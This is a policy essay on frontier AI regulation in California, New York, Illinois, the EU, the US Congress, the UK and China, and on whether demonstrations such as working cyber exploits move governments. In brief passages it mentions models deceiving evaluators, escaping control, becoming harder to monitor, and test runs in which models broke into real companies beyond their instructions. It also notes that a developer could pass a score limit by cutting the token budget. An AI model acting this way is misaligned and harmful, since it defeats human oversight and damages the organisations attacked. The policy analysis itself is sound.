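California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026. Large developers must publish and follow a framework that explains how they decide whether a model could cause a catastrophe. By the day they release a new model, they must also publish a summary of their risk assessments, the results, and the extent to which outside evaluators were involved. The law doesn't require them to use outside evaluators. The state's attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million for each violation.

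*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on putting such laws into practice, explains that the laws let companies design their own methods because companies hold much of the technical knowledge, but require them to disclose the evidence. Government bodies then verify the companies' claims, and legislators can use what is learned to write better laws. Verification is less developed than disclosure. The report says California still needs to strengthen its capacity for evaluating models and make sure it gets enough information about serious incidents.

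New York and Illinois have copied much of the approach. According to *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, 2026), New York will require developers to publish frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with California's 15 days. It can fine a developer up to $1 million for a first violation. The law firm Morrison Foerster, in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), says Illinois is the first state to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers. An auditor could discover that a company skipped a test it had promised to run, but perhaps not until months after the model's release.

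### The EU's Code of Practice

The EU AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to evaluate them, including by adversarial testing, and to reduce the risks they find. The Act gives little detail about how to test, so independent experts drafted a Code of Practice. The Code is optional, and providers can show that they comply in other ways (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Overview of the Code of Practice*, 2025).

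The safety chapter, written by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025), in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, takes a developer that signs it through these steps:

1. It defines measurable tiers of capability for each main risk, including at least one tier that the model has not reached, and justifies which risks it will accept.
2. It carries out a full risk assessment before release, with open-ended tests as well as fixed ones.
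3. It adds a safety margin to allow for weak elicitation, later gains in ability and safeguards that fail.
4. It goes ahead only if it finds the risks acceptable. Otherwise it must hold back, restrict or withdraw the model as necessary, add safeguards and assess the risks again.
5. It reports its reasons and results to the AI Office, with at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation.

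Officials can use the samples to spot a badly run test. Five random samples would include at least one spoiled run 83% of the time if a low token limit had spoiled 30% of the runs (1 − 0.7^5), but only 23% of the time if it had spoiled 5%. The AI Office can, however, ask for more samples.

The Code also has rules on elicitation, which no American state law has. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) summarises them. Signatories must use at least state-of-the-art methods that minimise both under-elicitation and deception by the model. These methods must match the abilities of people who might misuse the model and the way it is likely to be used. Suitable methods include extra computing power, agent software, tools, further training and better prompts. A developer could hardly meet this standard by testing only the public version of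 a model and reporting that it refused to answer.

Signatories also need qualified independent evaluators. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) lists two exceptions, one for models already shown to be comparably safe and one for developers that cannot find evaluators after reasonable efforts. Signatories must give the evaluators adequate access, which can include the model's written reasoning, its internal activity and the version with the fewest safeguards.

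After release, signatories must give enough outside evaluators free access to the model, again including the version with the fewest safeguards. Signatories normally cannot delay publication of the evaluators' findings by more than 30 business days. METR had weaker terms for its test of GPT-5.6 Sol because OpenAI could block any conclusion that relied on non-public information.

The Code comes close to a legal definition of a worst-case test. But each company sets its own tiers and decides which risks are acceptable, so two signatories could reach opposite decisions about equally capable models.

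### What the AI Office has enforced

The EU's duties began in August 2025, but the European Commission, which includes the AI Office, could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. It can now demand documents, evaluate models, order changes and impose fines. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, puts the maximum fine at 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

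The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Providers of models with systemic risk got extra questions about their testing and safety duties. Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies*, says the requests went to more than 30 companies on 1 September. Mätzler's date is probably more reliable because he is a lawyer who represents providers.

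On 11 September a Commission spokesman said that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). In November the Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about how many incidents their models had caused, where these had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

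Every enforcement step reported by late November was a request for information. In an open letter summarised by Uuk, three civil society groups urged the EU to move on to evaluations and, where necessary, fines and removal from the market. They complained that the most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves. Checking those declarations takes staff, and the unit that evaluates models had 36 people in July, according to Stan's *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026). The EU also depends on others to learn of incidents. Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face break-in from a company blog post, the Chinese business outlet Yicai (2026) reported.

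### The FRONTIER Act

Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced the *FRONTIER Act* (2026) in the US House in July as H.R. 9925. It would cover models trained with more than 10^26 operations, including later training. A model that used 9 × 10^25 operations in initial training and 2 × 10^25 in later reinforcement learning would qualify, with a total of 1.1 × 10^26.

The bill sorts developers into three tiers, based on their revenue and spending over the previous 36 months. Each tier has all the duties of the one above it in the table.

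| Tier | Who is in it | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Anyone who has trained, or started training, a covered model | Publish a report on each new model by the day of release; report critical safety incidents within 72 hours |
| Large | Over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion spent on AI development | Publish and follow a framework; pay for an independent audit each year; send the government regular summaries of risks from internal use |
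| Very large | Over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion spent on AI development | Hire a licensed independent verification organisation |

The two upper tiers require both revenue and spending, so a laboratory that had spent $5 billion but sold nothing would not need a framework. If it also did not release its models, it would not have to publish a report on them.

The framework must address catastrophic risk. The bill uses the same threshold as California's law, a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage. The harm counts only if the model contributes to it by helping with a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon, by carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by escaping control.

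The yearly audit checks whether a company followed its framework, while the verification organisation has the harder job of judging whether the framework and safeguards are good enough. It would report at least every six months, with access to unredacted records, staff and systems. The Commerce Department would license these organisations and could revoke a licence if models they had approved turned out to be inadequately protected. But developers would choose and pay them, and few companies are big enough to need one. Losing a single client might therefore cost a verification organisation much of its income, which gives it a reason to be lenient.

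The bill would also give the Secretary of Commerce emergency powers to suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a model that presented an "imminent catastrophic risk". A provisional order would need only a preliminary determination and would last up to 45 days. The developer could ask for a hearing within 10 days, and the Secretary would have to decide within 30 days of the request. A final order would need a written finding and would last 90 days, so the two orders together could keep a model off the market for 135 days before the Secretary needed a new finding to renew the final order. Courts could intervene only after a final order, except on constitutional claims. Breaking an order could cost $10 million a day.

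This is more protection than Anthropic had in June 2026, when the Commerce Department's letter gave it ninety minutes and no details. Under the bill, an order would have to state the reason for it and the conditions for lifting it. The bill would also make these orders the only way for any official, including the president, to restrict a model because of imminent catastrophic risk. But the June letter gave a different reason, the danger that foreign military intelligence would use the models, so a similar letter might still be lawful.

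### Other federal bills

The FRONTIER Act would stop states from imposing new duties on developers to disclose catastrophic risks, undergo audits or report incidents, which could override much of what California, New York and Illinois have passed. Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer take the opposite view in their outline of a SAFE AI Act, published on 19 November. Jacobs calls it "a floor – not a ceiling" for the states, according to her office's *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). The outline includes safety frameworks, incident reports, outside checks, civil penalties and emergency authority to stop a model that poses a serious and immediate danger.

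Senators Brian Schatz and Mark Warner introduced a third proposal on 24 September. According to Mills, it would set up a permanent AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department, with penalties of up to $250,000 per violation per day.

None of these proposals is law. The FRONTIER Act went to committee, and the SAFE AI Act had no bill text when its sponsors published the outline. Any bill that Congress has not passed by 3 January 2027, when its current term ends, will lapse. The new Congress will have Democratic majorities in both chambers, which may help the approach that leaves states free to go further.

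### The UK's refusal to require tests

The British government has relied on voluntary testing by AISI. When an MP asked about mandatory tests in October 2025, Narayan (2025) replied in *Artificial Intelligence* that AISI tests models "in voluntary collaboration" with developers. In a second parliamentary answer in April 2026, Narayan (2026) said that the UK believes in regulating the vast majority of AI systems at the point of use. He later sounded more open to a law. ITPro reported that in August he did not want to obsess over the mechanism, and in a September letter to a parliamentary committee, Narayan (2026) kept "the full range of potential interventions under consideration".

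Business secretary Jonathan Reynolds was firmer in a BBC interview on 6 December. Constantin (2026), in *Reynolds says UK AI law is 'not something any one country could pass'*, reports that he opposed making independent tests a legal duty, mainly because developers might withhold their best models from Britain. He also argued that no country could pass such a law alone, and that competition between the US and China drives much of the race. According to Corbett (2026), in *UK cannot pass a law to make AI risks go away*, he said that removing the risks was not as easy as passing a law. Officials also feared that AISI could lose its early access to American models if a new regulator were created.

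The fear of losing access is reasonable, since the White House briefly cut AISI off in September. But that happened without any British law, so avoiding one doesn't guarantee access. California and the EU have both passed laws on their own, though several of the main developers are based in California, and the EU is a much larger market than Britain. Reynolds's argument is therefore stronger against a power to block releases, which might lead a developer to skip the British market, than against a duty to publish test results that developers already have to publish in California.

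A committee of MPs had reached nearly the opposite conclusion three weeks earlier. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) lists ten gaps in British law, including no statutory access to models, no independent checks on safety claims, no safety evidence before release and no power to halt deployment. The committee notes that AISI is not a regulator and cannot make a developer act when their assessments differ. The committee's chair, Liam Byrne, says that Parliament can still set the terms for AI sold in Britain.

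### China's planned standards

China already checks some models before the public can use them. Its 2023 measures on generative AI require a security assessment and registration for services that could influence public opinion. These checks mainly concern the content of a model's output, not whether the model could help with an attack.

That may change. On 3 November 2026 China's economic planning agency said the country would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards covering the whole life cycle of AI systems, according to *China fits AI with a 'safety valve'* (ifeng, 2026). The same month an essay in the Communist Party journal Qiushi, *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?* (2026), warned that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints. If the new standards include tests for dangerous capabilities, they could matter abroad too, because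 Chinese companies make most of the strongest open-weight models.

### A dangerous result two weeks before launch

Suppose an American developer plans to release a model worldwide on 1 February 2027. It trained the model with 3 × 10^26 operations, had $8 billion in revenue last year and has spent $15 billion on AI in three years. On 18 January its testers find that a helpful-only version can break into well-defended software without human help.

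In California, New York and Illinois, the developer must follow its framework. If the framework requires extra safeguards at this level of ability, as OpenAI's does, launching without them would break the law. If the framework sets a higher threshold, the developer can launch on time. California requires it to publish a summary of the result by 1 February, though it can redact details that would endanger public safety. The developer could also rewrite its framework. If it raised the threshold on 20 January, California would give it 30 days, until 19 February, to publish the new version and a justification. Illinois's auditors would not start work until 2028.

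In the EU, a developer that has signed the Code must have its framework in final form by the day of the test, two weeks before release. It cannot release the model until it has judged the risk acceptable with a safety margin, and it needs outside evaluators unless an exception applies. The AI Office could ask questions or seek access, but it would struggle to finish its own evaluation in two weeks, though it could still act later. The maximum fine would be $240 million, compared with $1 million per violation in California.

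Suppose the **FRONTIER Act** were already fully in force, and the verification organisation decided on 18 January that its last favourable finding no longer held. It would have seven days to report this to the developer and the government. The developer would then have seven days to reply, and the organisation would have seven more to judge the reply. If everyone used the full time, the reply would be due on launch day and the judgement a week later. If the organisation saw an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to alert the Secretary by 21 January, and the Secretary could block the launch. The test result alone might not justify that, because strong safeguards could make a catastrophe unlikely.

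**The UK.** The developer need not tell anyone. If it has given AISI the model, AISI can advise it to wait.

The developer could also offer the model to US agencies under Executive Order 14409, but it is not required to. In most of these places, what happens on 1 February depends on the developer's own promises.

### Why few laws set a pass mark

Legislators have good technical reasons to avoid writing fixed test scores into law. A ban on any model that beat the average expert on the Virology Capabilities Test would have kept the leading models off the market from early 2025. Yet Active Site's laboratory trial that summer found no clear evidence that such models helped novices do the laboratory work.

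A fixed score limit can also encourage weak testing. Models score lower with a smaller token budget, so a developer near the limit could pass by cutting the budget. A law could also fix the budget, tools and training, but those rules would soon be out of date, and publishing the exact test would make it easier to game. Requiring developers to disclose their methods avoids these problems, and such a law is easier to enact because most leading companies already publish frameworks. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have gone further by banning the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm.

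The drawback is that companies decide how much danger the public should accept. The British committee argues that this decision must rest with a government accountable to Parliament. Companies also change their thresholds, as Anthropic did in 2026, and a law that enforces their own promises gives them a reason to promise less.

A law can set a standard of acceptable risk without naming a test. The FRONTIER Act's standard is whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, which is lenient. A model with $50 billion in expected benefits and a 10% chance of causing a $100 billion disaster would pass, because the expected loss is $10 billion. The benefits might go mostly to the developer and its customers, even though anyone could bear the losses. A stricter law could cap the probability of a catastrophe regardless of the benefits, but testers can't yet turn test scores into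 reliable probabilities.

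## Do demonstrations of danger change what governments will do?

Demonstrations of danger can change what governments do, but governments have also acted without them and done little after them. In 2023 the US and the UK acted on fears about AI although tests had found little danger. In 2025 the US government barely responded when Anthropic and OpenAI warned that their models might help novices make biological weapons. In 2026 the same administration reversed its position within weeks of learning what Claude Mythos Preview could do to software.

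### The 2023 wave

The test results of early 2023 were not alarming. ARC Evals had found GPT-4 ineffective at copying itself, and no government had a body that could check the finding. Governments were reacting instead to ChatGPT, which had shown millions of people what a language model could do, and to a May 2023 statement in which hundreds of researchers and company leaders compared the risk of extinction from AI to pandemics and nuclear war.

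In July seven companies promised the White House that they would test their models before release. On 30 October President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which told developers of the largest models to share their safety test results with the government. Two days later the UK opened the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, where the European Union and 28 countries, including the US and China, signed a declaration on the dangers of frontier AI. The UK and the US each announced a safety institute around the same time.

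The order lasted less than 15 months. According to Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment*, President Trump revoked it on the first day of his second term and three days later issued a new order on removing barriers to American leadership in AI. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) noted in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* that the revocation might also permanently stall a proposed Commerce Department rule on reporting models and computing power.

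The institutes lasted longer. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the American one in June 2025 and complained that people had used national security as a cover for censorship and regulation, but the institute kept testing models. When Mythos Preview appeared, both governments had experienced testers because of decisions they had made in 2023 with little test evidence.

### SB 1047

California's SB 1047, which state senator Scott Wiener introduced in February 2024, would have covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and over $100 million to train. Developers would have needed a safety plan and a way to shut the model down. The bill would have barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, such as mass casualties or $500 million in damage from a cyberattack.

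The legislature passed the bill in August. Representative Zoe Lofgren and other opponents told Governor Gavin Newsom that there was "little scientific evidence of harm" of this kind from advanced models, in an open letter quoted by Casper and colleagues. Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September, writing that California's approach must be "based on empirical evidence and science". He also objected that the bill selected models by size and cost, so it could miss smaller models in risky uses.

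The closest thing to a demonstration had come 17 days earlier, when OpenAI rated its o1-preview model a "medium" biological and chemical risk because it could help experts plan how to reproduce a known threat. The result was weak because OpenAI's own framework allowed the release of models at that level. A stronger result might not have saved the bill either, because OpenAI, Google and Meta all opposed it.

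After the veto, Newsom asked a group of academics for advice. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) presented their conclusions in June 2025. Newsom had found the evidence too thin for a ban on risky releases, but that September, exactly a year after the veto, he signed SB 53, which imposed a duty to disclose.

### The biological classifications of 2025

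Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with its ASL-3 safeguards on 22 May 2025. On the same day the US House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most of their AI laws for ten years. The Senate removed that provision in July by 99 votes to 1.

OpenAI classified ChatGPT Agent as High in biology on 17 July. Six days later the White House published its AI Action Plan. According to the Program for Public Consultation's *Majorities of Republicans and Democrats Overwhelmingly Favor the Government Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the plan opposes government regulation of AI on the grounds that it would impede American dominance. The plan called for CAISI to evaluate frontier models for national security risks and for better screening of synthetic DNA orders, but it put no new duty on developers. In December Trump signed an order against state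 AI laws.

A stronger response lacked both evidence and political support. The two companies had acted as a precaution and said they had no proof. Senior officials were hostile to the whole subject. Vice President JD Vance had told a summit in Paris that February that nobody would win the AI future "by hand-wringing about safety". California passed SB 53 four months after Opus 4 came out, but work on such a law had been under way since the veto.

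### Five episodes compared

The administration first reacted to Mythos Preview before AISI had published anything about it. heise online's *US government met with AI manufacturers before Mythos preview rollout* reports that Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent discussed AI safety with the heads of large technology companies about a week before the announcement. On 7 April, the day of the announcement, Bessent and Jerome Powell, then chair of the Federal Reserve, gathered the heads of large banks at the Treasury to make sure they were protecting their systems (Bloomberg's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic’s New AI* (2026) dates the meeting to that Tuesday). Public confirmation by an outside tester therefore can't have started the response, though it may have helped to sustain it. Officials may have had private briefings or tests to go on.

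| Episode | Was there a concrete result? | Did a government confirm it? | Was a proposal ready? | Who was at risk? | What followed within six months? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 and the 2023 wave | A weak one | No | Yes, testing before release | Society in general | Voluntary promises, with the summit and Executive Order 14110 about seven months after GPT-4 |
| SB 1047, 2024 | A weak one | No | Yes, a finished bill | Society in general | A veto and an expert group |
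| Biological classifications, 2025 | Suggestive test scores, but no proof | Not publicly | Yes, in company policies and state bills | Victims of a possible outbreak | No new federal duty on developers; SB 53 in California |
| Mythos Preview, April 2026 | Yes, working exploits | Yes, AISI | Yes, CAISI's existing agreements | Banks, hospitals and government networks | New CAISI agreements, Executive Order 14409, export controls and a federal testing framework |
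| Test incidents, July 2026 | Yes, real break-ins | In part, through AISI's report on its own tests | Yes, several bills | Hugging Face and a few others | By early December, EU questions and more proposals in Congress, but no new federal law |

The most useful comparison is between 2025 and 2026, because the president and most of the senior officials were the same. The evidence was much more concrete in 2026, and the likely victims were institutions with direct access to the Treasury. Officials could also act at once by getting software patched, whereas no similar measure could protect the public from a new pathogen. Lawder reported that the Treasury worked with the 11 largest banks to make sure they patched their software, and planned to do the same with smaller ones.

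The response to the July incidents suggests that demonstrations may have only a limited effect on policy, though the six months are not over. Models attacked real companies, which is more than Mythos Preview had done in April. Yet the federal testing framework that followed was already due on 1 August, and in September it still had no public guidelines on reporting incidents. Officials may have seen less need to act because the damage was small and the companies quickly changed their own procedures.

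Five episodes are too few to establish causation, especially since they involve different presidents and different levels of government. They do show that having a proposal ready is not enough to change what a government does, because all five episodes had one.

### Kingdon's policy windows

The American political scientist John Kingdon proposed a theory of such patterns in his 1984 book *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies*. He described three largely independent streams: the problem stream is what officials regard as urgent, the policy stream is the stock of worked-out proposals, and the politics stream includes elections, public mood and who holds office. Policy changes when the three come together in a "policy window", often after a dramatic event. People he called "policy entrepreneurs" then attach the proposals they already favour to the current problem.

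The theory fits 2026 quite well. Mythos Preview made the problem vivid. The proposal already existed, as Platformer notes, because government review before release was a Biden-era idea that Trump's own officials had mocked. The politics had also shifted, because David Sacks, the White House AI adviser who had most loudly dismissed safety concerns, had just left that job. Bessent acted somewhat like the entrepreneur, describing himself as "one of the point people on our AI policy", according to Semafor's *Threats to US payment rails helped trigger Bessent’s AI worries*.

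It also explains the failures. In 2024 California had a finished bill, but the governor was not convinced of the problem and powerful companies opposed the bill. In 2025 the White House was hostile, so even a worrying classification could not lead to policy.

One problem with the theory is that people can use it to explain almost any outcome afterwards, by concluding that one of the streams was missing. It also treats the streams as largely separate, but in 2026 the problem seems to have changed the politics. *AI Governance in the GCC States* (2025), which applies the theory to the Gulf monarchies, finds that directives from the top, rather than competition between many groups, drive the streams there. The American response of 2026 was somewhat similar, since a few officials designed it mostly in private and Congress passed nothing.

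A political opportunity to act also doesn't determine which policy a government chooses. On 6 May Kevin Hassett, director of the National Economic Council, said that the White House was studying an order under which companies would release models after proving them safe, "just like an FDA drug" (Bloomberg's *White House Prepares Order to Boost AI Security, Hassett Says* (2026)). Four weeks later Trump signed a voluntary scheme, although the evidence about Mythos Preview had not become any weaker.

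### Other explanations for the change in 2026

Officials mention fear of China more often than any other explanation, but they have used it to argue both for and against regulation. It was their main argument against regulation before April, and Trump gave it as his reason for calling off the signing in May. In June it became a reason for export controls on Anthropic's models.

Chris McGuire, who served on the National Security Council under Biden, argues in GZERO Media's *Could Mythos prompt Trump admin U-turn on AI regulation?* that the US can safely hold back a model only while China is several months from having its own. Bessent put the American lead over China at three to six months, according to the Miami Herald. Fear of China therefore helps explain why the review was short and voluntary, but not why the administration wanted one in April 2026, since the rivalry was already years old.

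Strong public support for testing also seems to have existed well before Mythos. In the Program for Public Consultation's surveys, 81% of Americans in 2024 and 79% in 2025 wanted AI programs that make important decisions about people to pass a government test before use, although the question was not about frontier models. In a Gallup poll taken before the Mythos announcement, 72% wanted independent experts to run safety tests.

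Public support for AI regulation remained high afterwards. In a May poll by Fox News (2026), 77% of registered voters called federal action on AI regulation extremely or very urgent, and 80% put protecting the public ahead of promoting innovation. Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026), a June poll, found that 89% of adults favoured making companies disclose safety test results and 80% would let the federal government block a risky system.

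With midterm elections due in November, numbers like these made it safer for Republicans to drop their opposition. Voters were also turning against data centres, which they blamed for higher energy bills. But an administration trying to please these voters would probably not have chosen a voluntary scheme with secret rules. *The AI Safety Majority*, a poll by the AI Policy Institute, which campaigns for AI regulation, found that voters preferred required review to voluntary review by 65% to 22%. According to *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026), the White House had still not published its framework on 13 October, three weeks before the elections.

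Company lobbying seems to have affected the details, such as how long the government may examine a model, more than the decision to act. Anthropic had wanted more regulation for years, but in the spring of 2026 it was in a dispute with the Pentagon and had little influence.

Real attacks are a more serious alternative to Mythos as an explanation. In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that hackers it believed were working for the Chinese state had used its programming tool, Claude Code, against about 30 organisations and had broken into a few. Bessent was also worried about attacks on the systems banks use to transfer money, and Semafor reports that Mythos added to that pressure. Yet the White House did not respond to the November disclosure by proposing pre-release testing. The following month it issued its order against state AI laws. Officials apparently responded less to a real attack that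 did limited damage than to a demonstration of what might come next.

Officials' statements also suggest that Mythos influenced the policy. Bessent called it "a step function change in abilities" and said that similar jumps would follow at Google and OpenAI. The White House opposed Anthropic's plan to extend access from about 50 companies to 120, Platformer reports, while the National Security Agency used the model to search Microsoft's products for flaws. Public statements can hide other motives, but these actions are consistent with the government believing that the model was both dangerous and useful. Of the competing explanations, the demonstration best accounts for the policy's timing, though the others account for much of its form.

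### Why GPT-5.5 drew less response

OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did not cause a similar alarm, which suggests that capability was not all that mattered. AISI reported on 30 April that the model had completed AISI's simulated corporate attack almost as often as Mythos Preview, according to Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026). On 22 June OpenAI released an updated GPT-5.5-Cyber, which scored 85.6% on the CyberGym benchmark, slightly above Mythos 5's 83.8%. The White House made no public comment, although it was keeping Mythos 5 from foreign users at the time.

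The models differed more than their scores suggest. In CyberGym, a model receives a description of a known flaw and has to make the program crash, which is much easier than building a full exploit. Epoch AI suspects that the benchmark is essentially saturated, so a lead of 1.8 points means little. Mythos Preview ranked ahead on Epoch's own broader index.

OpenAI's result was also the second of its kind, and officials were already planning a process for all such models. Anthropic had publicised the danger and withheld its model, while OpenAI released GPT-5.5 with strict safeguards, gave vetted defenders a less restricted version, and helped federal agencies and allied governments sign up for it.

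Personal relations probably also played a part. Axios' *White House quiet on OpenAI's Mythos-like model* (2026) mentions reports that personality clashes with Anthropic helped prompt the export controls. While those controls were in force, OpenAI was expanding its cyber partnerships in Japan, South Korea, the EU and elsewhere. A policy based only on capability would not have treated the two companies so differently.

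But days later, despite their good relations with OpenAI, officials asked the company to limit the release of GPT-5.6. Axios reported that this was the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch. Officials' concern about a model seems to have depended on its capability, though their relations with the company seem to have affected how harshly they acted.

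### Should policy wait for such evidence?

The veto of SB 1047 started an argument about how much evidence a government needs before it regulates AI. In a 2024 article quoted by Casper and colleagues, Rishi Bommasani and 16 co-authors wrote that if policymakers choose "highly committal policy", the risks "should meet a high evidentiary standard". Martin Casado, a partner at the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, went further, writing that AI policy should rest on evidence and not on "existential angst" (Casado, 2024). He argued that governments should leave existing rules alone until they understand the marginal risk, meaning the danger AI adds beyond that of ordinary computer systems.

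Casper and colleagues reply by distinguishing substantive rules, which limit what developers may do, from process rules, which limit how they do it. In food regulation, a ban on an ingredient is substantive, while a requirement for nutrition labels is a process rule. They argue that uncertainty can be a good reason to delay a substantive rule, but is a reason to adopt process rules quickly, because those rules produce the missing evidence. They list 15 process measures, including registration of models, outside risk assessments and incident reports. By their count in February 2025, the US had one of the 15 fully in place and the EU had nine.

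They also argue that the existing evidence is biased. Companies choose what to disclose, and lawyers advise them not to put dangers in writing because the documents may later turn up in court. Past success can also mislead, as it did before the space shuttle Challenger exploded on its tenth launch. For decades, the tobacco industry called for more research to delay regulation. Five of the 2024 article's 17 authors had undisclosed ties to companies that AI rules might affect, although that doesn't make the article's argument wrong.

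Critics might object that the 15 measures would burden developers or lead to stricter rules later. Casper and colleagues answer that leading companies already promise to do much of what the measures call for, and that stricter rules would follow only if the new information persuaded legislators. A better objection is that paperwork may not produce useful evidence. SaferAI found that companies' published frameworks were often vague, and requiring documents by law would not by itself make them informative.

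The two sides disagree less than they appear to. By 2025 prominent supporters of evidence-based policy were also calling for tests before release, more disclosure and legal protection for outside researchers. They also accepted that calls for evidence had sometimes served as an excuse for inaction. The two sides still disagree about when the evidence would be enough to act. Transformer argues that anyone who wants to wait should name the results that would justify action, in the form of if-then commitments. The benchmark under Executive Order 14409 is a trigger of this kind, but it is classified and leads only to an invitation to share the model.

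The events of 2026 give some support to each side. Waiting did not lead to a catastrophe, and the government acted once it had strong evidence. But no law required Anthropic to hold back Mythos Preview. If the first model with these abilities had been open-weight, its release would have created the danger at the same time as demonstrating it. Waiting is also riskier with a contagious pathogen than with cyberattacks, because a first cyberattack may do limited damage and defenders may learn from it.

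### The charge of self-interested alarm

Sacks has argued since before Mythos that Anthropic publicises danger for its own benefit. In October 2025 he accused the company of a "regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). Regulatory capture here means getting the government to write rules that only a large company can easily follow. In August 2026 he added that a regulator would create long queues for approval and handicap the US against China. He called it "a DMV for AI", after the American offices that license drivers.

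Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied that the company tries to propose rules that slow down frontier developers and give smaller competitors an advantage. Many of the rules it has supported exempt companies below a certain revenue or training cost, according to *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’* (Kahn, 2026). Kahn points out that San Francisco has more than 3,000 restaurants despite regulating them heavily.

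Amodei's reply is fairly convincing for public laws such as SB 53, which exempts smaller companies from most of its duties, but less so for the federal framework, which the largest developers previewed.

Alarm about a model can also help to sell it. Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $47 billion in May to $65 billion in August, though much of the increase came from demand for its programming tools. However, the company gave up general sales of Mythos Preview, and two of its products later came off the market because of the government's fears. Nobody planning a sales campaign would have wanted those removals, but Anthropic may not have foreseen them.

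A company's motive matters less if others can check its claim. AISI, which doesn't sell models, confirmed Mythos Preview's skill at attacking networks and then found nearly the same skill in a competitor's model. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that AISI sees such abilities as a by-product of general progress in programming and autonomy, so they are not something one company invented for publicity.

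Outside checks did not support everything Anthropic said. Epoch AI found much less clear evidence of a leap in finding flaws than in exploiting them. Axios reports that Anthropic expected another company to need 6 to 18 months to release a model with similar cyber abilities, but GPT-5.5 came close within weeks. Anthropic was right about the danger but seems to have overestimated its lead. Even if outside checks had confirmed every claim, that would not settle Sacks's complaint, because a company can use a real danger to argue for rules that suit it.

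### Risks that are harder to show

A working exploit is unusually good evidence for a politician, because it either runs or it doesn't and a bank can see at once why it should care. Casper and colleagues warn that policy based only on available evidence neglects harms that are hard to measure. Laboratory trials of how much models help with biology are slow and expensive, and demonstrating a working biological weapon would be far too dangerous. Evidence that a developer is losing control of its models is mostly in confidential records. Executive Order 14409 follows this pattern, since its benchmark covers only cyber capability.

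However, the focus on cyberattack has not made every government overlook other dangers. The FRONTIER Act also covers biological weapons and loss of control, and in November the European Commission asked developers about reports that models are becoming harder to monitor. The July incidents began as cyber tests and produced some of the clearest evidence so far that models can act beyond their instructions. The 2025 classifications had never drawn much US government attention to biological risk, so Mythos did not draw the government away from it.
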